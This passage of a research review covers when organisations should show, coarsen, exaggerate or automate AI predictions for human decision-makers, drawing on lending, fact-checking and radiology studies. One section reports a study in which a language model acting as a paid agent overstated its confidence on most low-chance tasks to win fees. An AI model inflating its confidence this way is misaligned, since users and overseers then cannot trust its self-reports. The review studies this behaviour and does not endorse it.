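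Collins also questions what caused the differences between the groups. Recruiters read in the instructions that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". They may have reacted to these words rather than the percentages. If so, an organisation could keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously. Collins expects the effect on time to replicate but doubts that the effect on accuracy will.

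If a less informative AI leads to more accurate decisions, the accuracy curve can't be convex, because on a convex curve predictions closer to 0 and 1 never reduce average accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore interpret the experiment as a case where an organisation might combine moderate predictions into one message and disclose only extreme ones. However, this interpretation depends on the weaker AI's advantage, which was small and uncertain. There is much stronger evidence that recruiters were less accurate than the 85% AI alone, a problem that automation would remove.

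### When advice helps someone who can investigate further

In Dell'Acqua's model, investigating has a fixed cost and always settles the question. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) instead lets people choose how much to investigate. The decision-maker reasons correctly, sees the AI's advice, and then gathers as much further information as she likes, at a cost that rises with the amount of uncertainty it removes. The paper measures the quality of her final decision without subtracting this cost, since an organisation often sees only the decision.

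They prove that advice never lowers average decision quality, whatever the AI and whatever the decision-maker's prior belief, if and only if decision quality is a convex function of the decision-maker's belief after the advice. This extends the convexity test for the accuracy curve to decisions with more than two possible states of the world.

With only two states, the function is always convex, so advice can't do harm on average. Suppose a person finds it worth investigating until she is 80% sure of either answer. If the AI predicts 0.5, she investigates and is right 80% of the time. If it predicts 0.85, she doesn't investigate and is right 85% of the time. A prediction stops her from investigating only if it makes her at least as sure as her own investigation would. Her accuracy when the AI predicts x is therefore the highest of 0.8, x and 1−x, which is a convex function of x.

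In Dell'Acqua's model, by contrast, the same prediction of 0.85 leads her to skip a step that would have made her certain. Whether effort crowd-out reduces accuracy therefore depends on what investigating involves. It is more likely to reduce accuracy when one document would settle the matter but takes some effort to open than when a person reads through a long file and can stop once she is sure enough.

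In Chen and colleagues' model, advice can make decisions worse once there are three states, even if the decision is still yes or no. In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who has one of three conditions. Treatment is worth 3 for the severe condition (10% of patients), 1 for the mild one (30%) and −3 for the third (60%). Not treating is always worth 0.

Without an AI, the doctor runs some tests before deciding. Her decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average, and subtracting 0.244 for the tests leaves her a payoff of 0.120. Suppose an AI then identifies every severe case perfectly but can't distinguish the other two conditions from each other. She treats all the severe cases, which is worth 0.300 per patient on average. A third of the remaining patients have the mild condition and would benefit from treatment, but the benefit is too small to justify testing for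 it, so she stops testing and treats none of them. The quality of her decisions falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300, although her own payoff rises because she no longer runs tests.

Automating the severe cases would not help. The doctor would know that the remaining patients didn't have the severe condition, so she still wouldn't test them. Withholding the AI's advice would restore the tests, but only if she had no other way of knowing which patients had the severe condition. An organisation could instead require tests for some of the remaining patients or reward doctors for doing them.

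Better advice can also make decisions worse before it makes them better. If the AI flagged severe cases for a random share of patients, decision quality would fall from 0.364 towards 0.300 as that share grew. If it then also began to distinguish the other two conditions, quality would rise towards 0.600, the value of treating exactly the right patients.

Chen and colleagues found a second kind of harm when people sort cases into four categories, three with high stakes and one routine. Advice that a case is probably routine can draw a person's attention to the routine category and away from the differences between the three high-stakes ones. The loss in their example is only 0.6%. They recommend that organisations monitor what people decide after receiving advice and how often they order tests, review records and check facts.

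The two-state result applies to an organisation's yes/no questions if all missed "yes" cases are equally harmful and all false alarms are equally harmful. If some "yes" cases are much more serious than others, a prediction that mainly identifies the serious ones could lead people to neglect the rest.

### When the person wants something else

In Xu's model, the organisation and the person disagree about when to say "yes", and effort plays no role. Each would choose "yes" above some cut-off probability, and the range between their two cut-offs is the "disagreement interval". Both see the AI's prediction, and the person also has a private signal that can take one of two values. After seeing the prediction, the organisation either decides the case itself or delegates it to the person.

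Xu proves that delegation is strictly better than automation if and only if one value of the private signal puts the person's probability below both cut-offs and the other puts it above both. In that case, the private signal changes his answer, and the organisation would agree with him either way.

Suppose a county considers a missed case of maltreatment to do 7 units of harm and an unnecessary investigation 3, so it wants to investigate any report with a probability of maltreatment above 0.3. A social worker who dislikes investigating does so only above 0.5. His own evidence either multiplies or divides the odds of maltreatment by 4. The table shows what happens at different AI predictions.

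| AI prediction | His probability if his evidence is against | His probability if his evidence is in favour | What he does | Better option for the county |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.41 | Closes every report | No difference |
| 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.73 | Follows his evidence | Delegate |
| 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.90 | Follows his evidence | Automate ("investigate") |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.97 | Investigates every report | No difference |

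When the AI predicts 0.70 and his own evidence points the other way, he closes a report that the county would want investigated. If his evidence were only worth 1.5 to 1, he would investigate all of these reports. A better-informed person can therefore make worse decisions from the organisation's point of view. Xu shows that this hurts an organisation only if it has to delegate, because otherwise it can make the decision itself.

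Automation doesn't solve the problem when the prediction is 0.15. The social worker may have evidence that raises the probability to 0.41, which is high enough for the county to want an investigation but not high enough for him to want one. If the county automated the decision, it would rely on the prediction alone and close the report.

A less informative AI can help here. Suppose the county receives 900 reports, 270 of which involve maltreatment. Its best AI gives 180 reports a 0.9 probability of maltreatment and the other 720 a probability of 0.15. A weaker version moves 80 of the high-risk reports, chosen at random, into the larger group. The probability stays at 0.9 in the smaller group but rises to 0.225 in the larger one. If the social worker's evidence supports a report in the larger group, he now estimates a probability of 0.54 and investigates.

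| AI | Missed cases | Unnecessary investigations | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative | 108 | 18 | 810 |
| None | 54 | 126 | 756 |
| Less informative | 36 | 134 | 654 |

The most informative AI is the worst of the three because the social worker ignores his own evidence when its prediction is low. The weaker version avoids this and still identifies some reports that the county can investigate automatically. It is also truthful, as long as the social worker knows how it groups the reports.

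This one-sided pattern is general in Xu's model. When the most informative AI isn't the best one to use, the organisation should usually keep the AI as informative as possible in one direction and weaken it in the other, just enough for the person to act on his private signal. In this example, moving 52 reports would be enough and would reduce the total harm to about 625. If the most informative AI's low predictions were more extreme, say 0.02, the county would do better to use it in full, because the social worker and the county tend to agree when the evidence is strong.

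The organisation should replace accuracy in the accuracy curve with its own measure of harm. In the example, the new curve is not convex because it jumps at a prediction of 0.2, where the social worker starts to act on his evidence. Selective automation helps when the prediction would lead him to overrule the AI against the county's wishes, but not when it would lead him to ignore useful evidence.

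Xu warns that requiring a person to make every decision can be worse than automating some of them, and that requiring the most accurate algorithm can be worse than having no algorithm. As an example of the first requirement, Xu gives the European Union's rule that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI effectively, although people can oversee a system without deciding every case.

### Overrides that are not mistakes

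The social worker weighs all his evidence correctly, so he is not under-responding to the AI when he overrules a prediction of 0.70. Given his contrary evidence, there is a 63% chance that the report involves no maltreatment. But by the county's reckoning, closing the report causes an expected harm of 2.6 units, compared with 1.9 for investigating it.

An organisation that sees only the prediction and the final decision could easily mistake this for AI neglect or overconfidence. Telling him how accurate the AI is would not help, because he already knows. The county would have to change his incentives, reduce the burden of investigating, or take over the decision in some cases.

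The direction of a social worker's overrides can suggest why he makes them. If he overrates his own evidence, he will overrule the AI in both directions, but if he dislikes investigating, he will mostly close reports that the AI rates as risky. Asking him for probabilities also helps. If they match how often maltreatment occurs, but he closes reports at 0.4 when the county would investigate them, his goals differ from the county's. This test works only if he has no reason to misreport his beliefs.

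Xu considers distinguishing these explanations important for future research. This is hard because a person's private information, which an organisation usually can't observe, can also explain an override. Experiments that vary what people see make it easier. Xu's results also assume that the organisation knows the person's goals and how informative his evidence is, so a county that misjudged these could weaken its AI without any benefit.

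### Learning when to disclose

An organisation can use Giacchetta and colleagues' disclosure rule without knowing why a prediction harms people's decisions or which of these models fits. The rule relies only on estimates of how often people err with and without the AI's prediction. The reduction in errors is called the value of information. If people misjudge a certain kind of email 30% of the time alone and 20% of the time with a prediction, the value is 10 percentage points. Under the rule, the organisation discloses a prediction if this value is above a threshold. The threshold is zero if there is no limit on disclosures, but may have to be higher if the organisation can disclose predictions in only, say, 30% of cases.

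People may be good at recognising legitimate emails but bad at spotting fraudulent ones, and a prediction may change one error rate more than the other. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore estimate how likely an email is to be fraudulent, how often people would misjudge it if it were, and how often they would misjudge it if it were legitimate. They do this separately for people with and without the AI, then combine the results into an overall error rate for each group.

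The researchers tested the method on past decisions about 1,000 emails and 1,200 distorted photographs. In the email task, people decided whether a message was fraudulent, and the AI helped by giving its predicted answer. In the photograph task, they chose among 16 categories, and the AI helped by listing likely ones. The table shows people's accuracy on cases set aside for testing.

| Task | No disclosure | Full disclosure | Best result with the learned rule |
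|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 79% | 76% | 81%, with a limit of 30% |
| Photographs | 77% | 85% | 86%, with a limit of 90% |

Showing people every prediction on the emails made them less accurate, but showing them a selection made them more accurate. A simpler rule, which disclosed the predictions for the emails a classifier found hardest, never did better than disclosing nothing. It kept disclosing predictions until it reached the limit, though the AI's prediction doesn't always help with a difficult case. When the limit was high, the learned rule also disclosed some predictions that did harm, and accuracy fell slightly below the level with no disclosure. The test set contained only 200 emails, so the three-point gap between full disclosure and none amounts to about six emails.

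If accuracy depends only on the probability that a message conveys, people can do worse with full disclosure than with none only if the accuracy curve is not convex. But this gap could also arise because people double-counted information they shared with the AI. The learned rule can handle either cause, since it uses decisions people made both with and without the AI's help.

### Advice people did not ask for

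Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two studies with 545 new participants in total, who each judged 20 emails or photographs. For some participants, the learned rule determined when the AI's help was shown. Others could ask for help and had an incentive to ask only when they needed it. Help was available for at most 6 or 14 of the 20 items.

On the photographs, participants were right 80% of the time under the learned rule and 77% when they chose for themselves (p = 0.025). On the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, not a significant difference. The rule may have had less effect on the emails because people were less willing to follow advice they hadn't requested. They followed email advice 85% of the time when it appeared automatically and 96% of the time when they had requested it (p < 0.001). On the photographs, where following advice meant choosing any category on the AI's list, the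 rates were 91% and 93% (p = 0.084).

The researchers suggest that people value something more when they have chosen it. But people probably also ask for advice when they have no firm view of their own, and would then be more likely to follow it even if they hadn't asked for it. The comparison covers the same pool of items for both groups, but it can't separate these explanations because participants decided when to ask. An experiment could separate them by granting only a random half of the requests and giving the same advice unprompted to other people who were equally unsure.

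The researchers also calculated what would have happened if they had automated the cases where the learned rule disclosed the AI's prediction, using the prediction in place of the participant's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 82% to 85% on the emails (p = 0.004) and from 80% to 82% on the photographs (p = 0.058). Participants therefore lost much of the benefit of choosing those cases well when they overruled the AI, and an organisation that is free to automate could recover it.

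## Changing how the prediction is shown when a person must decide

Automating confident predictions was part of the best policy in both the radiology and the fact-checking studies, but some organisations have to leave every decision to a person. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) gives the example of US lending, where algorithms handle many credit card and car loan applications with little human involvement, but people still make the final decision on mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, provide software that sorts applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". The lender must still check the borrower's documents, and it is liable if it sells the companies a loan that breaks their rules, even if the software recommended approval.

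Lenders also worry about lawsuits under fair-lending laws, because an opaque algorithm's decisions are hard to explain to a regulator or a court. Wells Fargo, which faced a class action over its Enhanced Credit Score, said in its defense that it used the score to send riskier applications to more experienced staff, not to decide them. Doctors similarly remain liable for the clinical decisions they make with an AI's help.

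If a person must decide every case, the organisation can still choose what to show her. It can withhold the prediction, replace the number with a category, recommend an answer only in some cases, overstate the AI's confidence, or adjust the prediction based on what she already believes. It can also train her to use the prediction better.

### Two categories instead of a number

Coarsening means replacing the exact prediction with one of a few truthful categories. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's model, a loan specialist forms her own view of an applicant and also receives a message from the AI. They mainly assume that stronger evidence from either source that the applicant will repay makes her more inclined to approve the loan. They don't specify how she combines the two sources.

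Suppose the message says only whether the AI's prediction is above or below a threshold. The specialist will reject the applicant either way if her own view is very negative, and approve either way if it is very positive. In between, she will follow the message. Coarsening can help her by grouping predictions she would wrongly overrule with stronger ones she would follow. In an earlier example, a fact-checker overruled a prediction of 0.9 but followed a message that conveyed an average of 0.95.

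If the organisation knew the specialist's own signal in each case, it could choose a threshold to suit that signal. Suppose half of all applicants repay and her own evidence is 4 to 1 against repayment, so she should approve if the AI's prediction is above 0.8. Predictions above 0.8 average 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. If she treats the AI's odds as their square root, she reads the message "above 0.8" as odds of about 4.4 to 1 and approves everyone she should. If she treats them as their cube root, she reads it as only 2.7 to 1 and rejects everyone. The organisation would then have to raise the threshold until the predictions above it averaged more than about 0.985. She would approve those applicants but still wrongly reject the ones between 0.8 and the new threshold.

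The organisation rarely knows a person's own signal, so it needs one threshold for all cases. Moving the threshold changes the recommendation for the cases near it. It also changes who follows the message, because raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, for example, makes "above" stronger evidence and "below" weaker evidence. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the best single threshold is close to the point where someone who had only the AI's prediction would switch from rejecting to approving. This holds if few people are close to changing whether they follow the message, and if the cases where people follow it resemble cases in general.

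The rule is easy to apply because it doesn't depend on which errors people make. If wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a bad loan costs three times as much as a good loan earns, the threshold is 0.75. But the rule only identifies the best two-category message. Whether that message works better than showing the exact number depends on how people respond to each.

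### The experiment with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this in late 2024 with 149 US loan specialists, who had 12 years' experience on average. Each specialist judged 50 real applications to the lender Home Credit, ten under each of five conditions. They saw the loan size, the applicant's income, age and time in their current job, and three credit scores, all of which the AI also had. They earned 10 cents each time they approved an applicant who had repaid on time or rejected one who hadn't.

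| What specialists saw besides the application | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's exact probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether it was above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above or below 70% | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI 82% of the time. Seeing the exact probability made specialists only two points more accurate than having no AI, a difference that could be due to chance. With the 50% threshold, they were four points more accurate than with the exact probability. Adjusting for differences in difficulty between applications reduces this advantage to 2.9 points, which is still statistically significant. Specialists also decided about 7% faster.

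The other two thresholds were no better than the exact probability. With a threshold of 70%, the message "below" covers many applicants who will probably repay. The specialists partly allowed for this by approving more "below" applicants when the threshold was higher, but they couldn't tell which had a 65% chance of repaying and which had 10%.

The 50% threshold helped mainly by leading specialists to approve good applicants they would otherwise have rejected, especially when they had put the chance of repayment between about one third and two thirds. They generally followed the message when their own estimate was between 40% and 90% and overrode it outside that range. Because of these overrides, they remained eight points less accurate than the AI alone.

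At the end, 69 specialists said they would prefer the exact probability, 45 a two-category message and 35 no AI. Those who preferred the two-category message would give up an average of 3.8 cents of their 10-cent bonus per case for it. However, when specialists set their own thresholds, many chose one above 50%, which would probably have made them less accurate. A lender that shows categories to its staff should therefore set the threshold itself.

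Some specialists benefited much more than others. Compared with having no AI, the 50% threshold raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6, although the two groups were about equally accurate without AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong used a statistical model to estimate the best of the three thresholds for each person. It moved 45% of specialists to a different threshold and predicted a further gain of 2.5 points. They haven't yet tested this prediction. The estimates for individuals are also uncertain because each person made only ten decisions per condition.

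### Why categories helped lenders but not fact-checkers

In the fact-checking experiment, people did about as well with three categories as with the exact prediction. This differs from the lending result mostly because the two groups had different information. The loan specialists had no information that the AI lacked, so their own view of an applicant added nothing to its prediction of repayment, and they could do no better than follow it. The fact-checkers could search the web, and what they found was often a better guide than an uncertain prediction.

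Suppose an AI gives an outcome a probability of either 0.6 or 0.9, equally often, and a person's own view puts the odds at 2 to 1 against that outcome. If she sees the exact predictions and treats her own view as separate evidence, she will overrule 0.6, which is odds of only 1.5 to 1, and follow 0.9. If she sees "above 0.5" for both, the average probability behind that message is 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, so she will follow it every time.

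| Who she is | AI prediction | Accuracy if she sees the number | Accuracy if she sees "above 0.5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan specialist whose view adds nothing | 0.6 | 40% | 60% |
| Loan specialist whose view adds nothing | 0.9 | 90% | 90% |
| Fact-checker with independent evidence | 0.6 | 57% | 43% |
| Fact-checker with independent evidence | 0.9 | 82% | 82% |

The category changes both people's answers in the same way. This corrects a mistake by the loan specialist but makes the fact-checker ignore good evidence.

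In their fact-checking data, Agarwal and colleagues found that showing the exact prediction was best for accuracy. They got a result like the lenders' when they instead calculated which message would make people agree with the AI as often as possible, whether or not the AI was right. That message had two categories, divided at about 0.52.

An organisation can check whether its staff's unaided judgements help to predict the correct answer once the AI's prediction is known. If they don't, a two-category message is promising. If they do, reducing the prediction to two categories may discard information that people need to weigh their own evidence.

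The lending experiment may overstate how often staff have nothing to add to the AI's prediction. The specialists saw a short summary of each application, whereas an underwriter may also examine documents or speak to the applicant. Dreyfuss and Hoong were planning further experiments in which people have information that the AI lacks.

### Recommending an answer only in some cases

People may treat a recommendation as more than evidence. If a loan officer wrongly rejects an applicant against the AI's advice, her manager may blame her more than if she had made a mistake by following it. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe a 2022 model by McLaughlin and Spiess in which a person suffers an extra penalty for such mistakes. With this penalty, even someone who reasons perfectly will follow the AI too often.

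Suppose the penalty makes a mistake made by going against the AI's advice feel twice as bad as one made by following it. If the AI recommends "approve", she will reject the applicant only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the loan will go bad. She should reject whenever she is more than half sure, so the recommendation makes her approve loans she should reject when she is between half and two-thirds sure.

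This matters most when the AI is uncertain, because her own evidence should then often decide the case. McLaughlin and Spiess found that an organisation can do better by recommending an answer only when the AI is confident, and showing the AI's information without a recommendation when it is uncertain. Since the penalty applies only to going against a recommendation, she is then free to use her own judgement in the uncertain cases. Firm recommendations in confident cases might also help a person who under-responds for other reasons, but the model was designed for the opposite problem.

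McLaughlin and Spiess later proposed a method for choosing recommendations from data, in a 2024 paper that Agarwal and colleagues discuss. The method is based on how a person would decide a case with each possible recommendation. An organisation sees only the decision she makes with the recommendation she receives, so it can't know exactly how she would have responded to another. The method therefore chooses the recommendations that do best in the worst case. They tested the method in a single-stage experiment.

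### Exaggerating the prediction

A more direct way to correct for under-response is to overstate the AI's confidence. If a person treats the AI's odds as their square root, the organisation could show her 0.988 when the AI's true prediction is 0.9. She would then treat the displayed odds of 81 to 1 as 9 to 1, which matches the true prediction. Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that people in some settings make better decisions with uncalibrated predictions than with calibrated ones.

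Exaggerating the prediction only works while people believe the displayed numbers. Agarwal and colleagues used their fact-checking data to compare the results a naive designer would expect from exaggeration with those that would follow once people learned what the numbers meant. The naive designer assumes that people will always respond to a displayed "1" as they did in the experiment, where it meant that the AI was almost certain. The designer therefore shows "1" whenever the AI's actual prediction is 0.75 or higher, and "0" whenever it is 0.32 or lower.

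| Policy, with people deciding every case | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exaggeration, if people take the numbers at face value | 74.7% |
| Exaggeration, once people learn what the numbers mean | 73.3% |
| Honest disclosure of the exact prediction | 73.5% |

The naive forecast is close to the 75.1% forecast for the best policy with automation, because the designer expects people to follow the exaggerated predictions almost always. Once people learn that "1" covers everything from 0.75 upwards, they treat it as the average of those predictions, and it becomes a coarse category that gives them less information than the exact number.

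A distortion that preserved every difference between predictions would avoid this loss, but it would stop working once people learned to interpret it. If the organisation always squared the AI's odds, for example, it would show a prediction of 0.9 as 0.988. People could eventually work out that 0.988 means 0.9, and they would then respond to it as they had responded to an undistorted 0.9.

The 0.2-point loss in the table is calculated from the accuracy curve. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test exaggerated predictions in an experiment. The calculation also doesn't show how quickly people would learn that the predictions are exaggerated. With feedback they would probably notice soon, since a quarter of the statements with an actual prediction of 0.75 are false even though the display shows "1". Exaggeration could work for longer where people rarely find out the correct answer. Once they discover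 it, they may distrust the AI more, which the calculation doesn't include.

Exaggerating the AI's prediction also does not reduce overconfidence. The fact-checkers gave the AI about half the weight they gave their own evidence, so doubling the AI's log-odds would restore the balance and improve their yes/no answers. But it would also make the probabilities they reported even more extreme, which would be a problem for an organisation that uses those probabilities, for instance to decide which claims need a second check.

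### AI agents that overstate their confidence

The designer in this calculation exaggerates to get more correct answers. An AI that earns money or engagement when people use it has a different reason to exaggerate. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who must decide whether to do a task herself or pay an AI agent to do it. The fee is less of a burden than doing the task herself, but the agent may fail. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and can report either one to her. It receives the fee even if it fails.

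The user doesn't know how able the agent is or whether it reports honestly, and she sees how it performs only if she gives it the task. The paper proves that, in a two-period version of the model, always reporting honestly can't be an equilibrium. If the user believed the agent was honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck. The agent would then have a reason to claim high confidence in a hard task, because doing so wouldn't harm its reputation for honesty. How much it exaggerates depends on how much it values the current fee compared with future ones, and on whether its reputation would survive a failure.

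Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks where its chance was low, and almost never reported low confidence where its chance was high. It exaggerated about 72% of the time where the theory predicts that an agent always will. The model also underestimated how likely the user was to give it the task, which may explain this behavior.

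The researchers also gave the model real multiple-choice mathematics questions and compared its stated confidence inside and outside the game.

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence in right answers minus that in wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was at least 0.90 | 86.8% | 74.0% |

An organisation could correct the first problem by calibrating the agent's reports against past results. It can't fully correct the second, because the reports are now less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two-period game, a trusting user lost 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent because of the misreporting. A user who knew exactly how the agent misreported would still have suffered 71% of that loss.

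The user in these calculations was a mathematical rule, so the study can't show how much people would believe the agent. But it shows that under-response can be sensible when a confidence report comes from a system with an interest in the decision. An organisation that wants people to give confident predictions more weight should first check that the confidence is informative. Deriving predictions from a measure the system has no incentive to distort, such as GPT-4o's word probabilities in the fact-checking study, may be better.

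### Fitting the AI's confidence to the person's

Even a calibrated prediction can be hard to use if it overlaps with what a person already knows. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a sensible person becomes more inclined to answer "yes" as either the AI's confidence in "yes" or her own rises. They prove that in some situations no decision rule with this property leads to the best decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated.

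The earlier clinic example shows why. For patients whose notes pointed to no disease, the AI's prediction was 0.67 and the radiologist's own estimate was 0.44, but only 29% had the disease, because both numbers reflected the same shadow. Suppose the clinic also has patients whose X-rays contain no evidence either way, so the AI predicts 0.5. For some of them, the notes lead the radiologist to estimate 0.40, and 40% of that group have the disease.

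| AI prediction | Radiologist's own estimate | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 40% |
| 0.67 | 0.44 | 29% |

Both numbers are higher for the patients in the second row, but the disease is less common among them. If a false alarm does half as much harm as a missed disease, the radiologist should order a follow-up when the probability of disease is above one third. She should therefore order one only for the patients with the lower numbers, a rule she is unlikely to discover.

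The AI's confidence is "human-aligned" if this never happens. For an AI prediction b and a person's own estimate h, the condition is:

P("yes" given b and h) ≤ P("yes" given b′ and h′) whenever b ≤ b′ and h ≤ h′.

When the condition holds, no rule does better than the best rule that treats higher numbers as stronger evidence. When the condition almost holds, other rules can do only slightly better.

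An organisation can achieve alignment through multicalibration, which means calibrating predictions within each of several groups of cases, not only on average. It first asks people for their own estimates and sorts past cases by those estimates, for example into low, medium and high. It then adjusts the AI's predictions until they match actual frequencies in each group. In the clinic, the AI would show 0.40 for the patients in the first row and 0.29 for those in the second, and the radiologist could order a follow-up whenever the number was above one third.

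She would have to understand that this number already takes her estimate into account. If she combined the AI's 0.40 with her own 0.40 as though they were separate evidence, she would arrive at 0.31 and wrongly skip the follow-up. The method also requires enough past cases in each group, and people must take the time to form a view before they see the prediction. They have less reason to misreport that view than if the system made the final decision, because they still decide for themselves and an honest report gets them a better prediction.

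Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in existing data on 471 Americans who had judged paintings, sarcastic comments, photographs of cities and people's incomes with an AI's help. The AI's confidence was best aligned in the city task, the only one where people with the AI outperformed the AI alone. This is only suggestive, because the tasks differed in many other ways.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a more controlled test by the same researchers, with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three of the groups, but the researchers varied its alignment by controlling which cards people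 saw. In the least aligned group, they showed people too few red cards when red was more common than the AI's confidence implied, and too many when it was less common.

Participants who first guessed the less common colour ended up choosing the right one at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups than in the least aligned group. But these groups saw different samples of cards, so the quality of their own evidence may also have differed. A fourth group provides a cleaner comparison because it saw the same kind of misleading samples as the least aligned group, but the researchers had realigned the AI's confidence using data from 302 other people. This raised the share of best guesses by only about two percentage points. The evidence for this increase was strong for participants whose first guess was right and weak for those whose first guess was wrong.

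The realignment reduced the largest alignment error only from 0.20 to 0.12, compared with 0.06 in the group that saw unbiased samples. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger benefit from a finer adjustment or more data. Two points is a small gain for asking everyone to judge each case twice, but realignment could be worthwhile where staff already record a first opinion, as some radiologists do before turning on the AI.

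### Training people to weigh predictions

Training could address people's errors directly, but in the research that Dreyfuss and Hoong review, training in statistical reasoning mostly had little effect unless it was extensive, such as a full course. The benefits also tended not to carry over to other kinds of problem. Some shorter exercises have reduced particular errors, such as confirmation bias. There has been limited success in stopping people from double-counting overlapping information, which seems to have been the most harmful error among the radiologists.

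The experiments with AI predictions also suggest that brief instruction and practice are not enough. The radiologists had studied examples of the AI's predictions. The loan specialists made ten practice decisions, learned how accurate they had been, and could look up details of the AI's performance at any time. The fact-checkers got feedback on every statement and became faster as they went on, but Agarwal and colleagues found that this experience had very little effect on their accuracy.

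None of these exercises was designed to correct a specific error, and none lasted long. Training to correct specific errors would have to differ between groups. The fact-checkers mostly needed to learn how often they were wrong when they felt sure, so an organisation could show them their record on cases where they overruled a confident AI prediction. The radiologists might benefit more from practice in identifying which features of an X-ray the AI had probably already taken into account. A trial of either kind of training should measure its effect separately for confident and uncertain predictions, because training that just made people follow the AI more often could improve their decisions on confident predictions and worsen them on uncertain ones.

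## How the best mix changes as AI improves

Training has so far done little to change how people weigh AI predictions, but the predictions have improved quickly. The fact-checkers in the 2024 experiment used GPT-4o, then a leading model. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate how the best policy would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026. They needed no new participants because their method separates the people, described by the accuracy curve V(x), from the AI, described by the distribution of its predictions. They kept the 2024 curve and replaced GPT-4o's predictions with Sol's.

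### The fact-checking policy with a newer AI

To limit costs, the researchers used a random sample of 5,000 statements. They asked Sol for the probability that each was true, once with web search and once without, and calibrated its answers. In the experiment, they had instead used GPT-4o's word probabilities. They also asked GPT-4o to state a probability, and comparing its two sets of answers shows how much the method matters.

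| AI | Full automation | People see every prediction and decide | Best policy | Share delegated under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, word probabilities | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, stated probabilities | 67.5% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 33.2% |
| Sol, stated probabilities, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| Sol, stated probabilities, web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

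The cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.69 stay the same because they depend only on the accuracy curve. A better AI changes how many predictions fall between them. Most of Sol's predictions in that range are also close to a cut-off, where people add little (2 percentage points at 0.65, compared with 12 at 0.5).

People contribute 2.3 points to the best policy with GPT-4o, but 0.4 with Sol and web search (calculated from unrounded figures). Each extra correct answer would take about 35 human judgements, up from about 20. An organisation with expensive staff should delegate only the predictions nearest 0.5, or none.

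The change matters more to organisations that have to leave every decision to a person. With GPT-4o, people who see every prediction are 0.8 points more accurate than the AI alone. With Sol and web search, they are 3.4 points less accurate than the AI, so they make a quarter more errors (17.0% compared with the AI's 13.6%). They still do slightly better than the AI on statements it is uncertain about, but they lose about 3.7 points on the ones it is confident about, which now make up 86% of the total. The better AI raises people's accuracy by 9 points, but its own accuracy rises by 13 points, and people miss the rest of that gain because they under-respond.

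### How reliable the forecast is

The 0.8-point gain with GPT-4o was always uncertain, because participants who saw every prediction in the second stage of the experiment scored 72.3%, a point below full automation. The loss with Sol is more certain. To match Sol's accuracy, people would have to avoid nearly all of the 3.7 points they lose on confident statements, which means they could almost never wrongly overrule a confident prediction.

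The difference in how the researchers obtained the predictions doesn't explain the reversal. GPT-4o's stated probabilities are much less accurate than its word probabilities, and barely more accurate than calling every statement true, which would be right 66% of the time. Models also seem to round the probabilities they state, which hides differences between statements. The comparison between the experiment's GPT-4o and Sol therefore probably understates how much AI improved. If we compare only stated probabilities, having people decide every case goes from a gain of 2.4 points to a loss of 3.4 points.

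The share of delegated cases is harder to interpret. GPT-4o's stated probabilities are less informative than its word probabilities, but they lead to a smaller share of delegated cases. This may be because the overall share of true statements is just below the upper cut-off of 0.69. Even a weak AI could then have many predictions slightly above the cut-off, and automating those cases would gain very little.

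With web search, Sol might have found the database and its labels online. Agarwal and colleagues think the number of remaining errors is evidence against this. Without web search, Sol alone still does 2.1 points better than people who see its predictions.

Many of those errors are not real. In the label check described earlier, Sol was the newer model, and 12 of its 20 apparent errors came from wrong or ambiguous labels. If the same proportion holds for all its apparent errors, Sol with web search is actually wrong on about 5% of statements, though the sample is small and the figure could be between about 3% and 9%. Some of the statements on which Sol appears uncertain may also have unreliable labels, and paying people to judge those would achieve little.

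The exercise depends most on the assumption that a curve measured with GPT-4o also describes people who use Sol. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for it. The study analysed the answers of online workers helped by either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. Among cases where the worker's first answer and the AI's answer were equally right or wrong, it found no sign that workers responded differently to the two models (p = 0.92). However, the workers saw the AI's answers without calibrated probabilities, and the comparison can't show whether people's responses have changed since 2024.

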